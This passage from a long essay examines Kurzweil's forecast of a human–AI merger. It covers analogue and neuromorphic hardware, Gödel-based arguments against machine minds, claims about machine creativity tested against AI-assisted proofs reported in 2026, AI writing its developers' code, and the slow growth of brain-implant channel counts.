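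Chips modelled on nervous systems are now called "neuromorphic", and many are digital. Hala Point, which Intel announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion digital neurons that communicate in spikes. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, is partly analogue. Its circuits follow the neurons' equations continuously and run about a thousand times faster than living cells, but each chip has only 512 neurons. Gilder writes in *Gaming AI* that AI "always works on an objective digital clock one step at a time" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020). This is true of nearly all commercial AI, but not of every machine that engineers can build.

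The more an analogue machine benefits from the physics of its own circuits, the harder it is to copy what it has learned. Kurzweil tends to pass over this drawback. Seth recounts how the researcher Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure programmable chips. Some of the resulting designs depended on where components lay in relation to the chip's power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. Thompson tried to fix the temperature problem by evolving designs in fridges set to different temperatures. A design that depends on such physical details may not work on another chip of the same model. Yet Kurzweil says one of the great advantages of machines is that one can learn a skill slowly and others can then download it in seconds.

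### Geese on the road

Mind Matters also quotes Eric Holloway on how time feels. He argues that if minds were computers, a mind would process another chunk of information at each tick, and all the minds on one computer would tick in unison. People plainly don't experience time like that. The article points out that a driver waiting for geese to cross the road experiences time differently from someone rushing to finish a report.

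The geese example counts against the argument, because the driver and the writer have the same kind of brain and live through the same physical minutes, yet experience them differently. If felt time already differs from physical time in people, there is no reason to expect felt time in a machine to match the ticks of its processor. A tick lasts less than a billionth of a second, and a program can detect one only if something in its memory records it. Two minds on one computer could share a clock without thinking the same thoughts or finding an afternoon equally long.

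Seth makes a more careful case in his 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. In a Turing machine only the order of the steps matters, so a computation would be the same whether the next step came after a microsecond or a million years. But brains are living tissue that must resist decay at every moment, and conscious experience, he writes, "does not stutter from one state to another; it flows."

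A smooth experience doesn't show that the process behind it is smooth. A film looks continuous at 24 frames a second, and an accurate simulation of a person would describe the flow of time in the same words as the original. But Seth is right that a program can represent a duration without taking that long to run. The 10 milliseconds in the model neuron's equation is a number that stays the same even if somebody pauses the computer for a year. Whether a mind could exist in such an interrupted process depends on whether consciousness requires particular hardware, and calculations about step sizes can't settle that.

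For a merger, though, it matters how long each step takes. An emulation running by itself could take a week to simulate each second, but virtual neurons joined to a living brain would have to keep up with it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres away would take at least 10 milliseconds to reply, even if it calculated instantly. A living neuron can pass a signal to its neighbour in about one millisecond. Kurzweil's cloud neocortex could run in time steps, but the parts that worked most closely with the brain would have to be nearby.

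## Proofs found by AI: is human creativity beyond computation?

A digital simulation can do only what a step-by-step procedure can do, however short its time steps. If people sometimes think in ways that no procedure could reproduce, Kurzweil's virtual neurons would miss part of human thought even if they kept up perfectly with the living brain. Gilder seems to mean something like this when he writes that people who predict a Singularity "defy the most crucial findings of twentieth-century mathematics and computer science."

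Mind Matters, which quotes the remark, offers Peirce's theory of signs as one of these findings. But Peirce died in 1914, and his theory is not a result in mathematics or computer science. Two theorems about the limits of fixed procedures, published by Kurt Gödel in 1931 and Alan Turing in 1936, are better candidates.

### A true sentence with no proof

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems. A formal system has axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof, and rules for deriving further statements from them. Both are so explicit that a computer could check any proof line by line. The system is consistent if nobody can use it to prove both a statement and its opposite.

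Gödel found a way to encode statements and proofs as numbers, so that a sentence of arithmetic can also be a sentence about what the system can prove. He then constructed a sentence, usually called G, which amounts to "G has no proof in this system". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the system contains a proof of G. Checking a proof is a mechanical matter, so the system can also prove that this proof exists.
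2. But "a proof of G exists" is the opposite of G. The system would then prove both G and its opposite, and would be inconsistent.
3. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G.
4. That is exactly what G means, so G is true.

This argument works for any consistent system that includes a moderate amount of arithmetic. It also leads quickly to Gödel's second theorem, that no such system can prove its own consistency. The argument is simple enough to carry out inside the system, so the system can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which the argument rules out.

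Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, Halt, existed. A programmer could use it to build another program, Contrary. Given the text of any program, Contrary uses Halt to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. Contrary then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if Halt predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it will run forever. Halt is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

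Neither theorem prevents a machine from answering a particular question. Turing proved that no single program can correctly determine whether every program will stop, but a machine can still prove that particular programs will never stop.

### Knowing that you are consistent

In *Minds, machines and Gödel*, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) concluded from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines. A machine has a limited number of operations and starting assumptions, so in Lucas's view it is a formal system in physical form. If it is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a sentence G, specific to that machine, that it cannot prove. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, and so can do something the machine can't. The same argument applies to any other machine.

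An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the result would be a different machine with a different G. Even a machine that kept adding such sentences automatically would leave one out. Lucas needed only one difference to show that a mind is not a particular machine, and he did not claim that minds are better than machines at everything.

The problem is the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel proved that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To go further than the machine, the person must know that the system is consistent. A person may reasonably claim to know this about a simple system of arithmetic. But if the machine is meant to model the person's own mind, the person must know that their own reasoning is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas before Lucas's paper appeared, according to the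 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*.

Mathematicians have reason to be modest about their own consistency. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it eleven years later. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are slips, which they correct when they notice them. In standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could assert that we live on Mars, and people don't assert that. This is a fair point about contradictions people notice, but an unnoticed one might never affect a person's other beliefs. Lucas also suggested that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. Perhaps we do, but that wouldn't mean we know we are consistent.

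C. H. Whiteley made fun of Lucas's argument with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everybody else can assert it consistently, but that hardly shows that they are a different kind of being from Lucas.

Paul Benacerraf objected that the system behind a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to understand well enough to find its Gödel sentence, G. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him. Even with their help, he would need to know that the system was consistent.

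The physicist Roger Penrose, whose quantum theory of consciousness grew out of this argument, offered a new version in 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures everything a mathematician can know by reasoning. The mathematician knows that this reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F must be sound. Adding the assumption "I am F" gives a larger system, F′, which is also sound if the assumption is true. The mathematician can then see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, although it is supposed to contain all the mathematician's reasoning. Penrose concluded that no formal system could do so.

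The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the weakest step in Penrose's argument is the mathematician's claim to know that their own reasoning is sound, and he argues that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself. Penrose answers that he means only "unassailable" truths, not the everyday mistakes that mathematicians later correct. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, complains that Penrose never makes clear what counts as unassailable. Many people in 1885 must have thought Kempe's proof was solid, but an error was found in it in 1890.

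In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded more carefully that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. This is because, if the mind were equivalent to some consistent machine, that machine's G would be true but no human could ever prove it. Lucas believes that Gödel rejected the second possibility. Gödel may have, but his theorem does not rule it out.

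Kurzweil replies in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* that people can't solve the unsolvable problems either. They make educated guesses and use rules of thumb that sometimes work, and machines can do the same, often faster. His example is the busy beaver problem, which is to find the most marks a Turing machine with a given number of internal states can write before it stops. No program can solve this for every number of states, and people have no general method either. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

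This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people can do what Turing proved impossible for programs, but not a complete one to Lucas, who needs only one truth per machine that a person can see and the machine can't prove. Putnam's objection to Lucas is stronger. Kurzweil also argues that human thought must be computable because brains are made of matter, matter follows mathematical laws, and algorithms can simulate the mathematics to any desired precision. He acknowledges this is a conjecture. Penrose rejects the last step because he expects the relevant physics to be uncomputable.

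Much of the forecast could still be correct even if Lucas were right. A machine that could never recognise its own Gödel sentence might still do every job a person does, including most of mathematics. The forecast of an artificial neocortex would be harder to defend, because a neocortex running on an ordinary computer could not add to whatever uncomputable insight people have. In a merger, though, the living brain would keep the insight it already had.

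### Marks and the Lovelace test

Robert J. Marks makes the more testable claim that computers can't be creative, in the 2020 conversation with Gilder that Mind Matters reproduces. Superintelligence would require software that creates better software, which creates better software in turn, and he thinks this takes creativity that AI does not have. If he is right, I. J. Good's intelligence explosion can never start. Elsewhere, Marks argues that no computer can have human creativity because it is "non-algorithmic".

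He needs some way to recognise creativity. He has endorsed the Lovelace test, which Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci published in 2001. They named it after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could not originate anything and would do only what people knew how to order it to do. A program passes if it produces something through a repeatable process rather than a hardware fault, and its designers can't explain how it did so, even with time to study the program's structure and data.

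Whether a computer passes then depends on what counts as an explanation. The engineers who built a language model can describe how they trained it and how it picks each word, and they could record every multiplication behind an answer. If that is enough, no computer will ever pass. But if they have to explain why the model produced one idea instead of another, today's models pass all the time, often with ordinary answers.

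The test also has the odd consequence that a program could stop being creative just because a researcher worked out what was going on inside it. Presumably Mozart would still be creative if a neuroscientist explained how he composed.

### Surprise without creativity

Gilder approaches creativity through information theory. Claude Shannon measured the information in an event by how improbable it was. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a one-in-a-thousand event carries about ten. Gilder holds that creativity consists of unexpected bits and, according to the Independent Institute's reviewer, concludes that they have to enter a computer from outside.

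Gilder doesn't explain why, but one can reconstruct an argument from Gregory Chaitin's work. Chaitin measures the information in a string of digits by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million digits of pi contain little information, because a short program can calculate them. A million coin tosses almost always contain about a million bits, because the shortest way to describe them is to list them. By this measure, a program with no input can't print anything that contains more information than the program itself. If creativity means new information, such a program can't be creative.

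The argument is valid, but the amount of information in a program's output is a poor measure of creativity. A program can get unlimited new information from a device that tosses coins, and language models already choose words partly at random. This randomness adds information to the output without making it creative. Chaitin's own model of creativity, in *Proving Darwin* (2012), also uses random changes, which gradually improve a program with help from an imaginary device that can solve Turing's halting problem.

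A proof can contain very little information and still be extremely hard to find. A fairly short program could list every possible proof in a formal system in order of length, check each one, and print the first that proves some famous theorem. By Chaitin's measure, that proof contains no more information than the program. But the search might take many times the age of the universe, and a mathematician who found the same proof in a month would have done something remarkable.

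Shannon's measure has a similar problem. Forecasters had given AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, so by his formula the news that it had done so carried about 4.3 bits, roughly as much as four heads in a row. Mathematicians are impressed when a result is improbable, correct and useful all at once, and neither measure captures correctness or usefulness.

### Who found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

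The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes in the first trillion whole numbers, and Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) notes that this prediction is off by just 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, the error in the predicted number of primes up to N will never grow much faster than the square root of N.

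On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a function that is zero many times over at each solution. The function can have only so many zeros, counting repeats, so the number of solutions is limited too. The method uses derivatives to count the repeated zeros, and whole numbers have nothing that works quite like a derivative.

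Alpöge and Claude replaced that step with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another of a different kind. Accounts of Alpöge's note differ on who deserves credit for it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found the substitute and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Freedom Bunker credits Claude with the whole step.

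Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he had the idea of combining two approaches from a toy version of the problem and guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." He acknowledges that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He has not published his prompts or said how much computing he used, so the exact division of labour is unknown. But Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* states that Claude was not working autonomously.

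Experts were astonished. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the Riemann hypothesis, told AFP that he had not seen the proof coming and didn't think any human had been close, according to NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026). A month earlier, Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis by 2050. An OpenAI model had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see even that in his lifetime, and he calls the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

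### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. That is too long for anyone to check by reading, so a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from Lean's axioms and rules.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* considers the worry that one computer is checking another's work. The kernel that checks the proofs contains no language model. It applies fixed rules literally, no matter who or what wrote the proof. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

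The kernel can't check whether the theorem proved is the Riemann hypothesis, so someone could prove an easier statement and give it that name. But David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had already written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched their statement.

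Dozens of people compiled the code separately and got identical proof files. They ran several checkers on the exported proof rather than on Alpöge's source files, in case the source files contained malicious code. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared full confidence in the result on 21 November. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, although James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician, points out that no human yet fully understands the proof.

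### A proof on the third day

A defender of Marks could say that Alpöge supplied the creativity and Claude the labour. Alpöge certainly contributed a lot, since choosing the right setting is often the hardest thing in mathematics. Another proof from the same month helps test this objection, because the person involved seems to have given much less mathematical direction.

In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that quantum computers have no exponential advantage on most random inputs if speed is measured by how often a computer has to read its data. They reduced this to the claim that if the value of a low-degree polynomial varies enough as its inputs change, at least one input must have a substantial influence on it.

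The start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture about quantum computers on 6 November. One of its researchers, David Turturean, had built a research system around an Anthropic model that was not yet public. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*, he gave the system the problem and afterwards checked its results. The system had a complete proof on the third day and later improved it twice. The crucial step was a new inequality, which the system proved by pairing up strings of zeros and ones. The proof also builds on earlier work by several human mathematicians, as most human proofs do.

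According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the Lean code. Turturean reviewed the paper and takes responsibility for it. Lean accepted the four final theorems without gaps or added assumptions. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Aaronson has written that he does not fully understand the proof but considers it correct.

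Some of the year's other results are weaker evidence of creativity. In July an Anthropic model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about polynomials. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed, saying in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* that there are a great many polynomials and machines are good at checking them. Claude also produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using dozens of agents that proved some 30,300 smaller theorems. But as Anthropic explains, it followed a version of an existing human proof, so the achievement was mainly translation.

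A result from August bears more directly on Lovelace's remark that machines do only what people order them to do. Anthropic had asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it produced a different new result in the same area of mathematics, which Anthropic calls an unintended by-product, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. People had ordered Claude to work on a problem, but they had not ordered it to prove that theorem and could not have, because nobody knew the theorem.

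Marks could still say that this isn't real creativity, because real creativity is non-algorithmic by definition. But then his claim no longer predicts that computers will fail at anything. In 2020 it seemed to make such a prediction, which has turned out to be wrong for mathematics.

### Software that writes better software

Marks's other example was software that creates better software. In 2025, Google DeepMind described a modest version of this, AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the ones that work best. AlphaEvolve sped up one piece of Gemini's training code by 23 per cent, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. People chose the task and the tests, but an AI wrote the improvement to the software that engineers use to build its successors.

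By 2026 this sort of work had become routine. In a securities filing in October, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The quantity of code is a poor measure of its quality, since a good programmer sometimes improves a system by deleting code. But the company probably wouldn't let Claude write nearly all its software if the software were getting worse.

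Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This figure is weaker evidence, because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it, people supervised the work that Claude led, and the company has an interest in making its product look capable. Even so, generous ratings alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise in six months.

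Marks described a chain in which each program creates a better one, and the first links now exist. People still lead most of the research and decide what counts as better. Nobody has shown that the chain would continue without them or speed up as Good expected. But Claude's share of the work at Anthropic clearly illustrates the mechanism behind Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns.

### Inside a fixed system

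None of this refutes Lucas or Penrose. Lean is a formal system with fixed axioms and rules, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a proof in that system. In principle, the slow program that lists every possible proof would eventually have found a proof of it too. The same is true of any theorem with a Lean proof, including those that people discovered, so no such theorem can be evidence that its discoverer thought in a way no algorithm could.

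Mathematicians know how to write a program that looks for exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis one at a time and stops only if it finds one. Alpöge and Claude have in effect proved that this program will run forever, which settles one extraordinarily difficult case of the halting problem. Turing's theorem allows this, because it rules out only a general method that decides every case.

Lucas's argument is about true sentences that a formal system can't prove. If Lean is consistent, there is such a sentence for Lean, and Lean can't prove its own consistency either. Mathematicians believe Lean is consistent because of other mathematics and long experience. A language model can write out the same reasons, but Lucas would say that it can't understand them the way a person does. More proofs found by AI wouldn't settle whether he is right.

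They wouldn't settle whether Claude understands its proofs either, because Searle's man with the rule book could in principle have produced the same 17 million lines, and the kernel would have accepted them too.

Alpöge worked closely with Claude on a problem he had cared about since childhood, and together they solved it. He now has to study the result like everyone else, because the most difficult parts of the reasoning took place in Claude. The merger Kurzweil forecasts is supposed to make such reasoning part of the person's own thought, which would take a far better connection between brain and machine than a keyboard and a screen.

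## Brain implants: is the link between brain and machine improving fast enough?

For anyone with working hands, a keyboard is still a better link to a computer than a brain implant. Brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from a brain or write signals to it, would have to carry far more information than they do today before a machine's reasoning could become part of a person's own thought. Kurzweil expects this to happen in the 2030s because he expects interfaces to improve about as fast as computers have. Gilder doesn't list this assumption, but the merger depends on it at least as much as on the six he names.

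### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's confidence comes from a feedback loop that he described in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001): engineers use the best tools of one generation to build the next. His simplest model has two parts. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to the power available:

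V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. The more engineers know, the faster they learn, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. Kurzweil then assumes that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the doubling time shrink.

For evidence, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century. The computing power that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. The trend continued as engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepts that any one technology follows an S-curve, in which progress is slow at first, then fast, then levels off. He expects a new technology to take over each time one levels off.

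This is good evidence about computers, but Kurzweil applies the law much more widely. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, complains that Kurzweil sees such curves everywhere, even in the resolution of brain imaging. Transport doesn't fit the law well. A reader commenting on LessWrong's *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* pointed out that the speed record for crewed aircraft dates from 1976. Another replied that satellites had replaced spy planes and that supersonic airliners lost money. This explains why aircraft stopped getting faster, but it also shows that a technology can stall for reasons the law doesn't include.

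The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, tries to show that the law leads to absurd results. He starts from Kurzweil's claim that twenty years' worth of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000, will take 14 years, and the next twenty years' worth will take seven. Bess keeps halving the time, so the fifteenth batch of progress takes about eight hours. But steady exponential growth doesn't halve the time for each batch. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, successive batches take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth takes 11 months. Bess makes a stronger objection when he says that real exponential processes end. A nuclear chain reaction, for example, stops when the explosion scatters its fuel.

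### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later founded a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil's timetable in *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2011). They said that faster hardware is no use without the software of intelligence. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the three ways they thought someone might get that software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They expected all three to be slow because of what they called the complexity brake, meaning that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become.

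In Kurzweil's equations, the brake means that b gets smaller as W grows. Suppose b is c/W, so that each addition to knowledge makes the next one harder to find. Then

dW/dt = (c/W) × aW = ac

Knowledge now grows by the same amount each year, even though researchers' computers keep getting faster. The disagreement is therefore about whether b stays constant in a particular field, and the history of computer prices can't show whether it does in neuroscience.

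Allen and Greaves give a reason to expect complexity to slow brain research sharply. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast a computer's billions of identical transistors with neural circuits that evolution and experience have refined one by one.

Kurzweil (2011) replied to Allen a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book. He had already made his best argument against the brake in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006). There he argued that the human genome contains the brain's design, and that the genome comes to only 30 to 100 million bytes once its repetitions are removed. He concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain.

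A short description can still be very hard to understand. The roundworm's genome has about 100 million letters, which fit into 25 megabytes uncompressed, yet nobody has emulated the worm. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argues instead that scanning lets people simulate a system they don't understand. This would work if a scan captured everything that mattered, but the worm's wiring diagram left out important chemical signals.

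Allen and Greaves were too pessimistic about building intelligence from scratch, since language models have advanced a great deal without a theory of the brain. AI Impacts noted that their essay gave too little evidence that progress would be too slow to meet a particular date. Allen and Greaves were closer to the truth about neuroscience. In May 2006 Kurzweil expected researchers to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions "within about twenty years". That time has passed, and nobody has done it for most regions. Extending the neocortex depends on neuroscience, which has progressed more slowly than AI.

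### Implants in late 2026

Most implants in current trials work in a similar way. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex fire much as they would for a real movement. Electrodes pick up the signals, and software trained to match signal patterns to movements steers a cursor or types a letter.

Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, is the best known of the companies. Its implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads thinner than a hair, according to Expansión's *Neuralink obtiene el aval de la FDA y avanza hacia la comercialización* (2026). On 25 November the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial will enrol people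 with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary movement. The implant remains experimental and doesn't restore movement or natural speech, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026).

The company's number of participants grew steadily from 21 in January to more than 30 by November, but Musk had promised "high-volume production" for 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Elon Musk*).

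Engineers measure cursor control in bits per second. Choosing one square out of 1,024 conveys 10 bits, so hitting one correct square a second scores about 10. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a fan site's summary of the company's publications, says that people using an ordinary mouse average 8 to 10. Several Neuralink participants have reached that range, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. By matching letters to imagined finger movements, participants have typed up to 40 words a minute. The company's next goal is 140, about the speed of conversation, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). These figures are Neuralink's own. The company sent a paper on its first three patients to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025, as PYMNTS (2025) reported.

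University researchers have published more about accuracy. In a trial by BrainGate, an American research consortium, two people typed by trying to move their fingers as if on a normal keyboard. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that they needed as few as 30 sentences to calibrate the system. The faster participant, who had a spinal cord injury, reached 22 words a minute and got 1.6 per cent of words wrong. That is 110 characters a minute, compared with 90 for an earlier BrainGate system that decoded imagined handwriting, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

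Implants that decode attempted speech can be faster. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported 62 words a minute from a woman with ALS, but the system got about 24 per cent of the words wrong. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported 97.5 per cent accuracy for a man with ALS, who used the implant to talk at about 32 words a minute. Both systems had a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Neither was as fast or as accurate as ordinary conversation, which runs at around 150 words a minute with few misunderstandings.

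Other companies make different compromises between signal and safety. Synchron slides its electrodes through the jugular vein into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. Surgeons don't have to open the skull, but the device has only 16 electrodes, as R&D World's *Neuralink brain implant enables ALS patient speak again* explains. Precision Neuroscience lays a film with 1,024 electrodes on the brain's surface. Fierce Biotech's *Precision Neuroscience study explores 1st human recipients* describes a pilot study in which five patients had the film placed temporarily during brain surgery.

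Paradromics reports the highest speed, more than 200 bits a second, but from tests on sheep. Its researchers played tones to the sheep and identified the tones from activity in the auditory cortex, which is different from reading what a person wants to do. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to avoid electrodes by using ultrasound. It raised $252 million in its first funding round, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. The company started without a working product, so the money will pay for research.

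| System | Electrodes | People | Best reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | 1,024, in the cortex | More than 30 | Over 10 bits a second; 40 words a minute |
| Synchron | 16, in a blood vessel | 10 or more | About 1 bit a second |
| Paradromics | More than 1,600, in the cortex | Early human testing | Over 200 bits a second in animals |
| Merge Labs | None; ultrasound | None reported | None reported |

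The figures for Synchron's speed and participants, and for Paradromics' electrodes, come from Live in the Future's *BCI bandwidth race*, a comparison that is already somewhat out of date.

More electrodes don't automatically make an implant faster. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first participant, lost usable signals from about 85 per cent of his threads within a month of surgery. He later reached 9.51 bits a second with only 15 per cent of his electrodes (about 150) active, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. Better software can apparently make up for the loss of many electrodes, at least for moving a cursor.

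### Restoring an ability and adding one

Arbaugh's brain had controlled his hands for more than twenty years before his accident, and it still produces signals for them. Neuralink's software has to learn to decode these existing signals, and Arbaugh can correct its mistakes by watching the cursor.

The brain has no existing code for a new mental ability. If engineers attached a bank of virtual neurons for thinking about five-dimensional shapes, nobody could say which real neurons should send it signals or what signals it should send back. The brain might learn to use it, just as people with cochlear implants often hear little but noise at first and come to understand speech over weeks or months. But they are learning to use a part of the brain that evolved to process sound, and the brain may have no comparable part for sensing five dimensions.

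Nautilus raises the possibility of a thought-controlled exoskeleton that makes a healthy person stronger. This would be an enhancement, but the brain would still be controlling something like a limb.

A memory implant comes closer to improving thought. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. They recorded how neurons fired when each patient successfully memorised a picture, then used electrodes to reproduce that pattern. Patients did about 35 per cent better on a memory test. The implant helped patients remember what they had seen, but it didn't supply knowledge from outside.

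Today's implant users get AI's help from software outside the implant. Bradford Smith, the first person with ALS to receive Neuralink's implant, has a chat program that suggests replies and reads them out in a copy of his old voice. It once suggested giving a horse lover "a bouquet of carrots", according to R&D World. Smith reads the suggestions on a screen and picks one, as anyone with a phone could. Vance therefore overstates the connection in *The Merge* when he describes Arbaugh as having AI "fused right into his brain". Arbaugh's implant reads the movements he intends, and the AI runs outside it.

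### Ten doublings

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording examined how many neurons researchers had managed to record at once since the 1950s. The number had doubled about every 7.4 years. Human implants have improved a little faster. The first BrainGate participant received 96 electrodes in 2004, and Arbaugh received 1,024 in 2024. That is 3.4 doublings in twenty years, or one every 5.9 years. (An electrode can pick up several neurons or none, so the two trends aren't strictly comparable.)

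Going from a thousand channels to a million takes about ten doublings, but a million may not be enough for a merger. The corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres between the halves of the brain, is the best example of a link that joins two large pieces of neocortex into one mind. It has about 200 million fibres, and matching that number from 1,024 electrodes would take about 17.6 doublings.

| Time per doubling | A million channels | 200 million channels |
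|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | 2100 | 2156 |
| 5.9 years | 2085 | 2130 |
| 1 year | 2036 | 2044 |

If the number of channels in brain interfaces doubled every year, it would match that of the corpus callosum just before Kurzweil's date of 2045. At either of the rates researchers have achieved, nobody alive today is likely to see that happen. A link to a machine might need fewer channels than the corpus callosum has, but at these slower rates it would be ready by 2045 only if it needed vastly fewer.

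Neuralink has planned for something close to the fastest rate. McGill's *2026 Annual Report* gives the company's targets as more than 3,000 channels by 2026, 10,000 by 2027 and 25,000 by 2028. Meeting them would mean doubling the number of channels about every ten months from Arbaugh's operation in 2024. In late November 2026 the implant still had 1,024 channels.

Optical methods have advanced much faster than electrodes, and researchers can already record about a million neurons in a mouse. But they do this by altering the animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, and by replacing part of its skull with a window, procedures that few healthy people would agree to.

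Transistors improved quickly because engineers could keep shrinking them, but neurons stay the same size, and the brain can tolerate only so much heat and damage. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) notes that every thread Neuralink inserts displaces tissue. To avoid this, the patent, granted in November, proposes growing neurons outside the body and laying them on the cortex, where they would send their own fibres into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read the new neurons, and light would stimulate them. Kurzweil counts on this sort of change of method when an S-curve levels off, but a patent doesn't show that the method works in people.

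### Ten bits a second

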